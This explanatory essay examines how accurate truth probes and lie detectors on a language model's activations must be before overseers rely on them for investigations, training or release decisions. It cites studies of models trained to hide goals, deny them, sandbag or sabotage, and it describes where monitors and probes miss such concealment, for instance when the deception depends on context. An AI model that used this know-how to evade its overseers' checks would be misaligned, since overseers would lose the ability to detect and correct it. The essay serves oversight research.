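# How reliable readouts of an AI model's internal knowledge must be before overseers can act on them

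## What a readout of internal knowledge is, and which decisions it could inform

A readout is any method that reports what a model internally represents as true, whether it works from the model's activations or through special questioning or training. A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. These numbers are the activations, and the user doesn't see them. Researchers have found that they often carry information about whether a statement is true, sometimes when the model goes on to write something false.

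Safety researchers want readouts for cases where overseers cannot check a model's answer. The model may know more about the subject than they do, or the question may be about the model's own goals. Getting a model to report what it knows in these cases is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In principle, a developer could use a reliable readout to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or rely on what it writes. How reliable the readout must be depends on the decision.

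### How a truth probe is made

The best-studied readout is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. A truth probe classifies statements as true or false. For *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran 1,594 statements through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. Half the statements were true, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and half were false. At a given layer, they recorded the activation at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. This gave them 4,096 numbers and a label for each statement. They trained the probe on 1,116 statements and tested it on the other 478.

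Training consists of finding 4,096 weights, one for each number. The probe's score for a statement is

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the statement's activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, w is the list of weights, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, a standard fitting method, adjusts w until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. To score a new statement, one runs the model on it, takes the activation from the same layer and position, and applies the formula. The model does not have to answer anything. On the held-out city statements these probes separated true from false almost perfectly from an early layer on.

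An even simpler way to find w is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) did in *The Geometry of Truth*. In the larger models they studied, probes trained this way only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y") classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy, so the probes had learned something more general than arithmetic. To test whether the direction affects a model's output, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations of a 13-billion-parameter model while the model processed a false statement, then checked whether the model would label the statement TRUE. When they used a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations, the response shifted 85% of the way to the model's usual response to true statements. The model's output therefore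 depends at least partly on this direction.

It is less certain what the direction represents. All the statements were simple and uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". This is a serious gap for an overseer, because a probe that tracks common belief will be wrong when the model's internal knowledge is more accurate than that belief. Such probes can also fail on new kinds of statement, as Poulis and colleagues found with counting and multi-step arithmetic.

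An overseer will often want a lie detector, which flags statements the model itself believes are false, rather than a truth probe. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) counts as a lie any statement that a model believes is false when generating it, whether or not there is an intention to deceive. Building a detector requires examples where the model's belief is known, and these are harder to find than true and false sentences. To get them, *Did you lie?* (2026) kept only questions that the model answers correctly under a benign prompt, then collected honest and lying answers to them. It followed each answer with a question such as "did you lie in the last message?" and trained a probe on the activation at the model's yes or no. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead adapts a truth probe by placing the same true and false statements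 in the assistant's half of a conversation.

Some readouts need no access to activations. The simplest is to ask the model again in a neutral context. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found multiple-choice questions that the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers correctly when asked neutrally but wrongly when the prompt implies that the user means harm. Another is to train the model for honesty on unrelated material and then question it. In their five test settings, this raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and to 65% with suitable prompts. A third is to train models to describe internal states in words, though *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cautions that apparent self-knowledge may not require genuine access to those states.

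### From a score to an error rate

A probe gives a score and a decision needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose a threshold above which the readout raises a flag. Suppose, as an illustration, that a lie detector examines 100 statements by a model. Twenty are knowing falsehoods, and at the chosen threshold the counts are these:

| | Flagged | Passed as clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehoods | 16 | 4 | 20 |
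| Honest statements | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of falsehoods that the detector fails to flag, here 4 of 20, or 20%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of honest statements that the detector flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 16 of 24, or about 67%.

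Unlike the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, precision depends on the base rate, meaning how common falsehoods are among the statements examined. If only 2 statements in 100 were false and the detector kept the same miss and false-alarm rates, precision would fall to about 14%. Accuracy also depends on the base rate. The detector in the table is right 88 times out of 100, but one that never flagged anything would be right 80 times because 80 of the statements are true.

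Most research papers first report AUROC rather than any of these figures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The table's 20 falsehoods and 80 honest statements form 1,600 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the falsehood scores higher in 1,440 of them. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it does not determine the miss rate at the threshold an overseer will use.

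### The evidence that models know more than they say

A readout adds something only if the model holds information that its ordinary answers leave out. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) provides a way to measure this. It pairs each correct answer to a question with plausible wrong ones, and scores the answers with a function that uses the model. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that function, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This knowledge is external if the function uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it may also use the model's activations. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal knowledge exceeds the highest measure of external knowledge.

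In a later version of their paper, Gekhman and colleagues work through the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Their example has two correct answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Scoring each answer by the probability that the model would write it ranks three pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer is right, and using the probability of "True" as the score, ranks five correctly, and a probe on the activations ranks all eight correctly. An overseer would still need to find a suitable threshold for the probe, because it scored Volvo Buses at only 0.465 and Volvo at 0.080, and a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

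The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the right one if it had not come up, and had another language model grade them against the known answer. They trained the probe on separate questions that had no names in common with the test. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge in all three models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma, and a smaller run on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave 12.5%. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

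Gekhman and colleagues treat the gap they found between internal and external knowledge as a lower bound, since a better probe might find more internal knowledge. But the definition of external knowledge calls for the best possible scoring function, and the study tried three, so a better use of the model's outputs would shrink the gap. Most later findings support this.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single edit, and asked whether each one followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, but a probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Much of this apparently hidden knowledge was also available from the model's output scores, where the margin by which it preferred YES to NO gave an AUROC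 of 0.89. The margin was too high for valid and invalid conclusions alike, so moving one cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008. These were synthetic tasks, and nobody has shown that the same holds for much larger models or messier questions. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that activations improved predictions of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about 3 percentage points, a difference within the noise.

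Letting a model reason before it answers also closes part of the gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models using only their outputs, and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original surrounding text from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but could not recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reasoning produces answers that almost never appear in repeated sampling without it, and that weaker models gain more. So the gap in *Inside-Out* looks real, but anyone who can read output probabilities or let the model reason first may be able to close a good part of it.

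The evidence so far concerns knowledge that a model fails to bring out, but overseers worry more about knowledge that a model withholds, where the evidence is more limited. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They then trained probes on Alice prompts only and applied them to Bob prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. The harder test had an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so 75% means an AUROC of just under 0.8. These models were not rewarded for hiding the answer from a probe, and probes might work less well on a model that was.

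Wang and colleagues tested something closer to deliberate concealment. Their settings included a model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and they allowed no labelled examples from those settings, reasoning that real overseers would have none. Asking the model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Using an honesty-trained version as the judge gave 0.88, and truth probes did worse than these simpler methods. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports median AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, for simple linear probes on models with hidden goals. That test included only lies where the model's written reasoning shows the goal, so an overseer with access to the reasoning might also catch them by reading it.

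### Four decisions, three demands

Whether an AUROC of 0.88 is good enough depends on what happens after the flag, and there are at least four possibilities.

Of these decisions, opening an investigation requires the least reliability from a readout. A false alarm wastes some working hours, and a miss leaves overseers about where they would have been without the readout, as long as the clean result doesn't make them less vigilant. Mallen and colleagues note that a readout can help even when it is no more accurate than other sources, provided its errors are not correlated with theirs.

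Accepting a single answer is different because someone acts on it when the readout raises no flag. Suppose a model states that a piece of code has no security hole, and the readout doesn't flag the statement. The overseer then needs to know how likely an unflagged answer is to be false. In the table above, that chance is 4 in 76, or about 5%, which may be acceptable for a restaurant recommendation but is clearly too high for a power station.

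Developers could also use readouts as training labels. Wang and colleagues suggest, as a more speculative use, that an honest version of a model could help set the rewards for the original. Training would then reward and strengthen any falsehood the readout misses, so a miss rate measured before training may not hold afterwards. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest this use only if the detector is robust enough to train against.

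Finally, readouts could inform the decision to release a model or trust it with more authority. An audit before release is one of the uses that Wang and colleagues propose, though they leave open whether present techniques are strong enough. Overseers must judge the whole model rather than a single statement. Their one decision covers many later uses, most of which they have not seen, and they may be unable to reverse it. The readout's miss rate per statement does not directly give the chance of clearing a model that hides something dangerous, because asking many questions gives overseers many chances to catch it, unless the readout fails on all of them for the same reason.

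These decisions place three demands on a readout, and the importance of each varies widely between decisions. The first is accuracy, meaning that misses and false alarms are rare enough given the harm they could cause. The second is coverage, because a readout that is never wrong about cities doesn't help if the danger lies in the model's plans and nobody can use the readout to check them. The third is good worst-case behaviour, which matters as well as average behaviour for the gravest decisions, because a readout of what the model believes and a readout of what a human judge would conclude can agree on every question anyone can check.

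## Working out the error rates a decision requires

The accuracy a readout needs depends on how harmful its mistakes would be, how common concealment is and what overseers do after a flag. Overseers therefore have to start with the decision and work out the error rates it requires.

### When a suspicion is worth acting on

Suppose an overseer suspects that a model is concealing something, and can either act, for instance by withholding the model, or let it pass. Call the probability of concealment p. Acting against an honest model has a cost, C_false alarm, and so does letting a concealing model pass, C_miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false alarm, and the expected cost of letting the model pass is p × C_miss. Acting is therefore the cheaper option when

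p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer should act whenever the probability of a problem is above 10%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive the same rule for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, and trace this kind of calculation to Charles Peirce's 1884 work on the profit from forecasting tornadoes.

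Each cost is the difference between the outcome if the overseer acts and the outcome if they don't. If the overseer would act too late to prevent any harm, C_miss is zero and even a perfect detector is worthless. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) makes this point about video-call fraud, where identifying a fake caller prevents nothing if the employee has already sent the money.

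How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what follows it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a training scheme in which a lie detector sends suspect responses to a more careful, more expensive labeller. A false alarm there wastes some of the labeller's time. In a variant, a flagged response immediately receives a negative reward, so a false alarm penalises a truthful response and distorts the training data. The same detector could therefore be acceptable in the first scheme but harmful in the second.

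### How a result changes the probability

A readout helps by changing p, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how often a result occurs when the model is concealing something, divided by how often it occurs when the model is not. For a flag, it is recall divided by the false-alarm rate. For a clean result, it is the miss rate divided by one minus the false-alarm rate. With 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, a flag multiplies the odds of concealment by 8 and a clean result multiplies them by about 0.22.

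Different detectors can score best on the two ratios, and a third may have the highest overall accuracy. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) asked language models to judge whether a response contained a covert attempt to influence the user, such as disguised advertising or an invented consensus. Half of the responses did, and the judges were not told what kinds of manipulation to look for. They read only text, not activations, but the calculation is the same. The last two columns below are calculated from the average error rates reported in the paper.

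| Judge | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Flag multiplies odds by | Clean result multiplies odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 20% | 19% | 4.2 | 0.25 |
| o3 | 72% | 52% | 3% | 16 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 2% | 66% | 1.5 | 0.06 |

GPT-4.1 has the highest accuracy, but a flag from o3 is much stronger evidence of manipulation, and a clean result from Claude Opus 4 is much stronger evidence of its absence. However, Claude Opus 4 also flags two-thirds of the innocent responses. These models are old, but the newer GPT-5.4 still missed 27% of the manipulative responses and flagged 10% of the innocent ones.

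### Results that cannot change the decision

A readout has no value for a decision if the overseer would do the same thing whatever the result. Doctors face this problem with tuberculosis, which they often have to treat before they can confirm it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes two limits on the probability of disease before the test, and the test can change what the doctor does only between them. Below the lower limit, even a positive result leaves the disease too unlikely to treat, and above the upper limit, even a negative result leaves it too likely to ignore.

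For a readout, the limits in odds are

lower = (C_false alarm / C_miss) × (false-alarm rate / recall)

upper = (C_false alarm / C_miss) × ((1 − false-alarm rate) / miss rate).

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a concealing model is 999 times as bad as withholding an honest one. The detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate can then change the decision only if the overseer's initial probability of concealment is between about 0.0125% and 0.45%. If the overseer starts at 5%, a clean result would reduce the probability to 1.2%, which is still above the 0.1% at which withholding the model becomes the better option. The overseer should therefore withhold the model whatever the result, and can skip the test. Böttcher and Felder show that the cost of running a test such as a readout narrows the useful range further.

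### Case A: many answers

Suppose a lie detector monitors 100,000 answers, of which 100 (0.1%) are knowing falsehoods and 99,900 are honest. With 90% recall, it flags 90 of the falsehoods and misses 10. The number of honest answers it wrongly flags depends on its false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
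| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Ho and colleagues use the same figures for deepfake calls. They add that with a 1% false-alarm rate, precision would be 47.6% if one call in 100 were an attack and 0.9% if one in 10,000 were, but the AUROC would be the same in both cases.

A precision of 8% may be high enough, depending on what overseers do with a flag. If someone reads each flagged answer, they will find a falsehood in about one of every twelve, compared with one in a thousand if they picked answers at random. By the cost rule, checking a flag is worthwhile as long as missing a falsehood is more than about 11 times as bad as making a needless check. If each flag automatically shut down a customer's system, there would be 999 needless shutdowns and 90 justified ones, which would be much harder to defend. Only about one unflagged answer in 10,000 would be a knowing falsehood.

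Real detectors are often much weaker than this one. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were invented, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. At a base rate of 1–2%, even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each invented reference it caught. Human reviewers can also do badly. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 benign ones. If sabotage occurred in 1% of cases and those rates held, only 1.6% of their flags would be correct. The rates might not hold, because the researchers had told the auditors to start from a 50% chance of sabotage.

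The number of flags that staff can investigate limits the acceptable false-alarm rate. If they can investigate 200 flags in case A, the 90 true flags leave room for 110 false ones, so the false-alarm rate can be at most 110 in 99,900, or 0.11%. With ten times as many answers and the same staff, the 900 true flags alone would exceed the 200 that staff can investigate. The overseer would then have to raise the threshold and accept lower recall.

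Overseers can stay within a budget by investigating only the highest scores. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a monitor that measures how far an AI agent's activations lie from those in runs known to have succeeded. They set its threshold to flag a chosen share of good runs, which was 10% in their main results. That rate would produce 9,990 false flags in case A. They conclude that when failures are rare, such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it.

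Researchers often compare detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%, as *Telling FIBS* does. At that rate, the paper's best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on another language model, Kimi K3. This comparison is useful, but false alarms at a rate of 1% per step add up quickly. If they were independent, an honest run of 50 steps would have about a 39% chance of at least one.

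Requiring several suspicious signs before raising a flag can still produce many false alarms if the system checks enough signs. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, each with a 0.5% chance of an innocent match, and flags anyone with at least 15 matches. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, which raises the chance to 0.0226% per person and produces about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. An overseer who asks a model 1,000 questions and counts suspicious answers has the same problem.

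A better way to raise precision is to check only high-stakes moments, such as a large transfer of money, as Ho and colleagues suggest. This works if deception is more common there. Another way is to require a second readout to confirm each flag. If both readouts have 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, both will flag 81 of the 100 falsehoods in case A and only about 10 honest answers. Böttcher and Felder also assume independence for medical tests, but acknowledge that real results may be correlated. Two probes trained on the same activations could easily make the same mistakes.

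### The polygraph as a precedent

Government agencies faced these problems long ago with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other physiological responses while a person answers questions. The US Department of Energy used it to screen employees for spies. In the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee estimated the results of testing 10,000 employees, including ten spies. It assumed an accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.90, which was higher than it thought real screening could achieve. The last two columns below are calculated from the committee's counts.

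| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% | 0.08% |

With the lenient threshold, the test classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. Declaring every employee loyal without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. Passing lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%. Yet the committee met a widespread belief among officials that anyone who passed was "cleared", and it worried that this would lead agencies to relax their other precautions. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for employee screening.

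The same test can be useful when the base rate is high. The National Research Council gives the example of a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold at which it catches half of the guilty. If investigators already think a suspect is 50% likely to be guilty, a failed test raises that probability to 81%. In a population where one person in 1,000 is guilty, someone who fails the test has only a 0.4% chance of being guilty. When the committee varied accuracy, threshold and base rate, the base rate had by far the largest effect on the number of false alarms per true catch.

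The committee noted that this arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy, so it also covers a lie detector for language models. But other parts of its case are specific to the polygraph. It doubted that the polygraph could ever be very accurate, because fear of being disbelieved can produce the same bodily responses as lying. That gives no reason to think a model's activations are equally ambiguous. False alarms about employees also threaten their careers and civil liberties, whereas a false alarm about a model's answer may take only a few minutes to check.

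Another difference is that doctors often screen with imperfect tests because they have a more accurate test for people who test positive, while the committee found nothing comparable for the polygraph. Overseers of a model can sometimes follow up by running the disputed code or asking the same question in hundreds of separate conversations, but they may have no good follow-up when the question is about the model's long-term goals. The polygraph may also deter people who believe it works, an advantage overseers should not count on with a model.

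Screening thousands of employees is much more like case A than a release decision. A release decision concerns one model, and overseers may start with a suspicion far above one in 1,000. That higher suspicion makes a flag more informative but the model harder to clear.

### Case B: one release

Suppose overseers think a new model has a 5% chance of concealing something dangerous, and their readout flags 5% of honest models. They will release the model only if a clean readout lowers the chance of concealment to 0.1%. Under the cost rule, this target means they consider releasing a concealing model 999 times as bad as withholding an honest one.

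The starting odds are 1 to 19, and the target odds are 1 to 999. A clean result multiplies the odds by the miss rate, m, divided by 0.95, so the overseers need

(1/19) × (m/0.95) ≤ 1/999,

which gives m ≤ 0.018. The readout may miss at most about 1.8% of concealing models, and it would take well over a hundred different concealing models to demonstrate such a rate even without a single miss. The rate applies to the overseers' whole procedure for judging a model, not to single statements.

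The human auditors in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* missed 25 of 55 sabotaged cases. With error rates like theirs, a finding of no sabotage would lower the estimated probability of sabotage only from 5% to about 3.5%.

The false-alarm rate has little effect on the required miss rate. If the readout flagged 20% of honest models instead of 5%, the highest acceptable miss rate would fall only from 1.8% to 1.5%. The false-alarm rate has a much larger effect on the probability that a flagged model is concealing something. At the rates required in case B, a flag raises that probability from 5% to about 51%. Given how the overseers weigh the two kinds of error, withholding the model is clearly right, but there is still almost an even chance that it is honest, so they should investigate further before retraining or abandoning it.

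The highest acceptable miss rate is very sensitive to the starting probability and the target. The table gives its values for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Probability before the readout | Target 1% | Target 0.1% | Target 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No readout needed | 9.4% | 0.94% |
| 5% | 18% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 0.38% | 0.038% |
| 50% | 0.96% | 0.095% | 0.0095% |

Two people who agree on the 0.1% target and on everything about the readout can therefore disagree about whether the readout is good enough. A readout with a 2% miss rate meets the target for someone who starts with an estimate of 1%, but falls far short for someone who starts with 20%.

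### Who sets the target and the starting probability

The target error rates depend on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the developer is poorly placed to decide that alone. It bears much of the cost of a delayed release, while other people may bear most of the harm from a dangerous one. The National Research Council considered a similar trade-off, between the careers of loyal employees and the chance of catching a spy, and held that elected officials or their appointees should make such decisions. It also advised against a formal cost-benefit calculation, because the estimates would be weak and there was no common scale for comparing, for example, staff morale with a slightly better chance of catching a saboteur.

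This objection applies to case B as well. Nobody can measure whether one mistake is 999 times as bad as another. But overseers who refuse to choose a number still take a risk when they release a model. If they start with a 5% chance that a model is concealing something, and their readout misses 20% of concealing models and flags 5% of honest ones, then a model it doesn't flag still has about a 1.1% chance of concealing something. The calculation lets them estimate the risk of releasing that model, even if the inputs are rough.

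Setting the threshold by intuition can give a very different answer from calculating it. Most of the doctors in the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed said they would not treat a patient for tuberculosis if the probability of disease was below 20–50%. Calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at about 2–3%. The doctors' estimates of the separate harms were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to come from how they weighed those harms against each other. They may have considered a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. That may be a defensible value, but it should be stated openly. Overseers could do this by writing down separately how bad each outcome would be, before they see the readout's result.

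The starting probability is harder to estimate because there is rarely a good record to base it on. The National Research Council could set rough bounds for spies by citing one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. Overseers of a new model don't have a comparably large set of similar models to draw on.

Overseers who disagree about the starting probability can sometimes avoid the dispute by reporting the error rates and letting each person apply their own. *HALLMARK* points out that ranking detectors by the ratio of recall to false-alarm rate gives the same order at every base rate, although their precision changes. Overseers can also work out the highest starting probability at which a clean result would still meet the target. Suppose a readout misses 0.5% of concealing models and flags 5% of honest ones, and the target is at most a 0.1% chance of concealment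 after a clean result. The highest starting probability is then about 16%, so people who start at 2% and at 15% could both agree to release a model that gets a clean result.

If the disagreement does affect the decision, overseers can plan for the worst case among the views they consider reasonable. Engineers who assess safety-critical software do this formally with conservative Bayesian inference, which *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, uses the evidence to update every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs, and reports the least favourable result. In case B, if everyone agreed only that the starting probability lay between 1% and 20%, the overseers would use 20%, and the highest acceptable miss rate would be 0.38%.

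Which prior is cautious depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that no single prior is the worst case for every purpose, and that reusing one for a different question leads to unjustified optimism. In case B, a 20% prior is cautious for deciding whether a clean result is enough to release the model. But it makes a flag look like strong proof, because it gives an 83% chance that the flagged model is concealing something, compared with 17% from a 1% prior.

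## Deciding which facts the readout must cover

The 1.8% limit in case B applies to everything a concealing model might hide, but researchers measure a readout's miss rate only on the questions they ask. A readout can therefore pass every test and still leave out a fact relevant to the decision. A readout's coverage is the share of decision-relevant facts that overseers can ask about and get an answer on.

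Suppose, for illustration, that the readout in case B misses 1% of concealing models when the thing they hide is among the facts it covers. If a share g of concealing models hide something else, and overseers take the lack of a flag as a clean result, the miss rate over all concealing models is

g + (1 − g) × 1%.

If g is 10%, the overall miss rate is 10.9%, and a clean result lowers the probability of concealment from 5% to only 0.6%, six times the target. Better accuracy on the covered facts would barely help, since a readout that never missed one would still leave the probability at about 0.55%. With a 1% miss rate on the covered facts, g would have to be about 0.8% or less to meet the target.

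### Facts nobody asks about and facts the model does not represent

Overseers may never think to ask the decisive question. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that standard probing needs a separate probe for each proposition, so it cannot find a proposition nobody anticipated. A truth probe is more flexible because it can score any statement, but someone still has to write the statement.

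Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a research goal, meaning a system that would list an AI system's beliefs and goals as they arise. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log would have to be limited to the most significant beliefs, or to those active at the time. The closest existing method he describes uses one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match the names with the countries. It can report that Greg lives in Italy without anyone having written that sentence, but it can report only facts about names and countries.

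Other questions are easy to write, but the model may not know the answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's call for solutions, limits ELK to "straightforward" questions, which have an unambiguous right answer that the model knows. A model may not know how it would act with far more authority than it has ever had, and some of what it does represent may not match any human concept.

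Whether a model represents a fact can also depend on the conversation. *Telling FIBS* describes a model trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny having this goal, but to behave like the original model with free-tier users. A probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flagged only 2% of the denials to free-tier users, no more than its false-alarm rate. One interpretation is that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when talking to free-tier users. An overseer who questioned the model only as a free-tier user would see almost no denials flagged, even though the model was still misdirecting enterprise customers.

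Changing the context can sometimes close this gap. The probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another model, which researchers had trained to hide deliberate underperformance in mathematics. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. But an overseer who has such an example already knows much of what they wanted the probe to detect.

### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

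Abstentions are easier to notice than these gaps, because the readout reports them. Allowing a system to answer only when it is confident enough is called selective prediction. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, combine a classifier with a rule that decides, for each case, whether to give the classifier's answer or "don't know". The rule compares a confidence score with a cut-off. If the system answers C questions correctly and E wrongly, out of N questions put to it, then

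coverage = (C + E) / N

selective risk = E / (C + E).

Selective risk is the error rate among the answers given. Coverage here is the share of the questions asked that are answered, so it can be 100% even if nobody asked about most of the facts the decision depends on.

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve. In one of Geifman and El-Yaniv's image tests, the system had an error rate of 4.9% when it answered 96% of cases and 0.9% when it answered 79%. The curve depends heavily on how well the confidence score picks out the errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports a test in which a 7-billion-parameter model answered science questions. With a score based on the likelihood of each answer, the model could answer fewer than 1% of the questions while keeping its error rate at 10%. Asking the model to verify its own answers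 raised that share to 46%. But on questions about common misconceptions, self-verification did worse than a different likelihood score, so a curve from one kind of question may not hold for another.

An error rate therefore means little without the coverage at which it was measured. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares abstaining systems only at matched coverage. A system that always abstains makes no errors, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that its selective risk is undefined, because there are no answers to average over.

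Suppose a readout answers 1,000 questions and gets 4% of them wrong. Its developers then let it abstain, and it answers only the easiest 600.

| | Questions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Easiest questions, answered | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Remaining questions, set aside | 400 | 37 | 9.25% |

The reported error rate is now an eighth of what it was because the readout abstains on the harder questions, but it is no better at answering any question than before. Abstaining is useful if overseers investigate those 400 questions in some other way. If they record them as clean, they are worse off than if the readout had answered, because 363 of its answers would have been right and might have exposed a problem.

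If the readout abstains equally often on honest and concealing models, an abstention does not change the probability of concealment. An overseer in case B who starts at 5% stays at 5%, which is fifty times the target. If the readout abstains more often on concealing models, an abstention raises the probability of concealment. Overseers should therefore record an abstention as unresolved until other evidence settles the question.

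Overseers also can't assume that the readout will abstain where it is weakest. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) covers several classifiers, including one that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who most need the test because they may not have been diagnosed or treated. Across five datasets, average accuracy improved when the classifiers abstained more often. For the worst-served group, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell in the X-ray test. It fell steadily in a test on photographs of faces, where the classifier's most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

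A lie detector could fail in the same way if the lies in its training data shared an incidental feature that real concealment lacks. Its worst mistakes would then be among the 600 confident answers, so overseers need error and abstention rates for each kind of fact the decision depends on, as well as the averages.

### Deceiving with true statements

A lie detector checks only for falsehoods, so it isn't designed to catch statements that are true but misleading. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested whether models can mislead in this way and whether truth probes would detect it.

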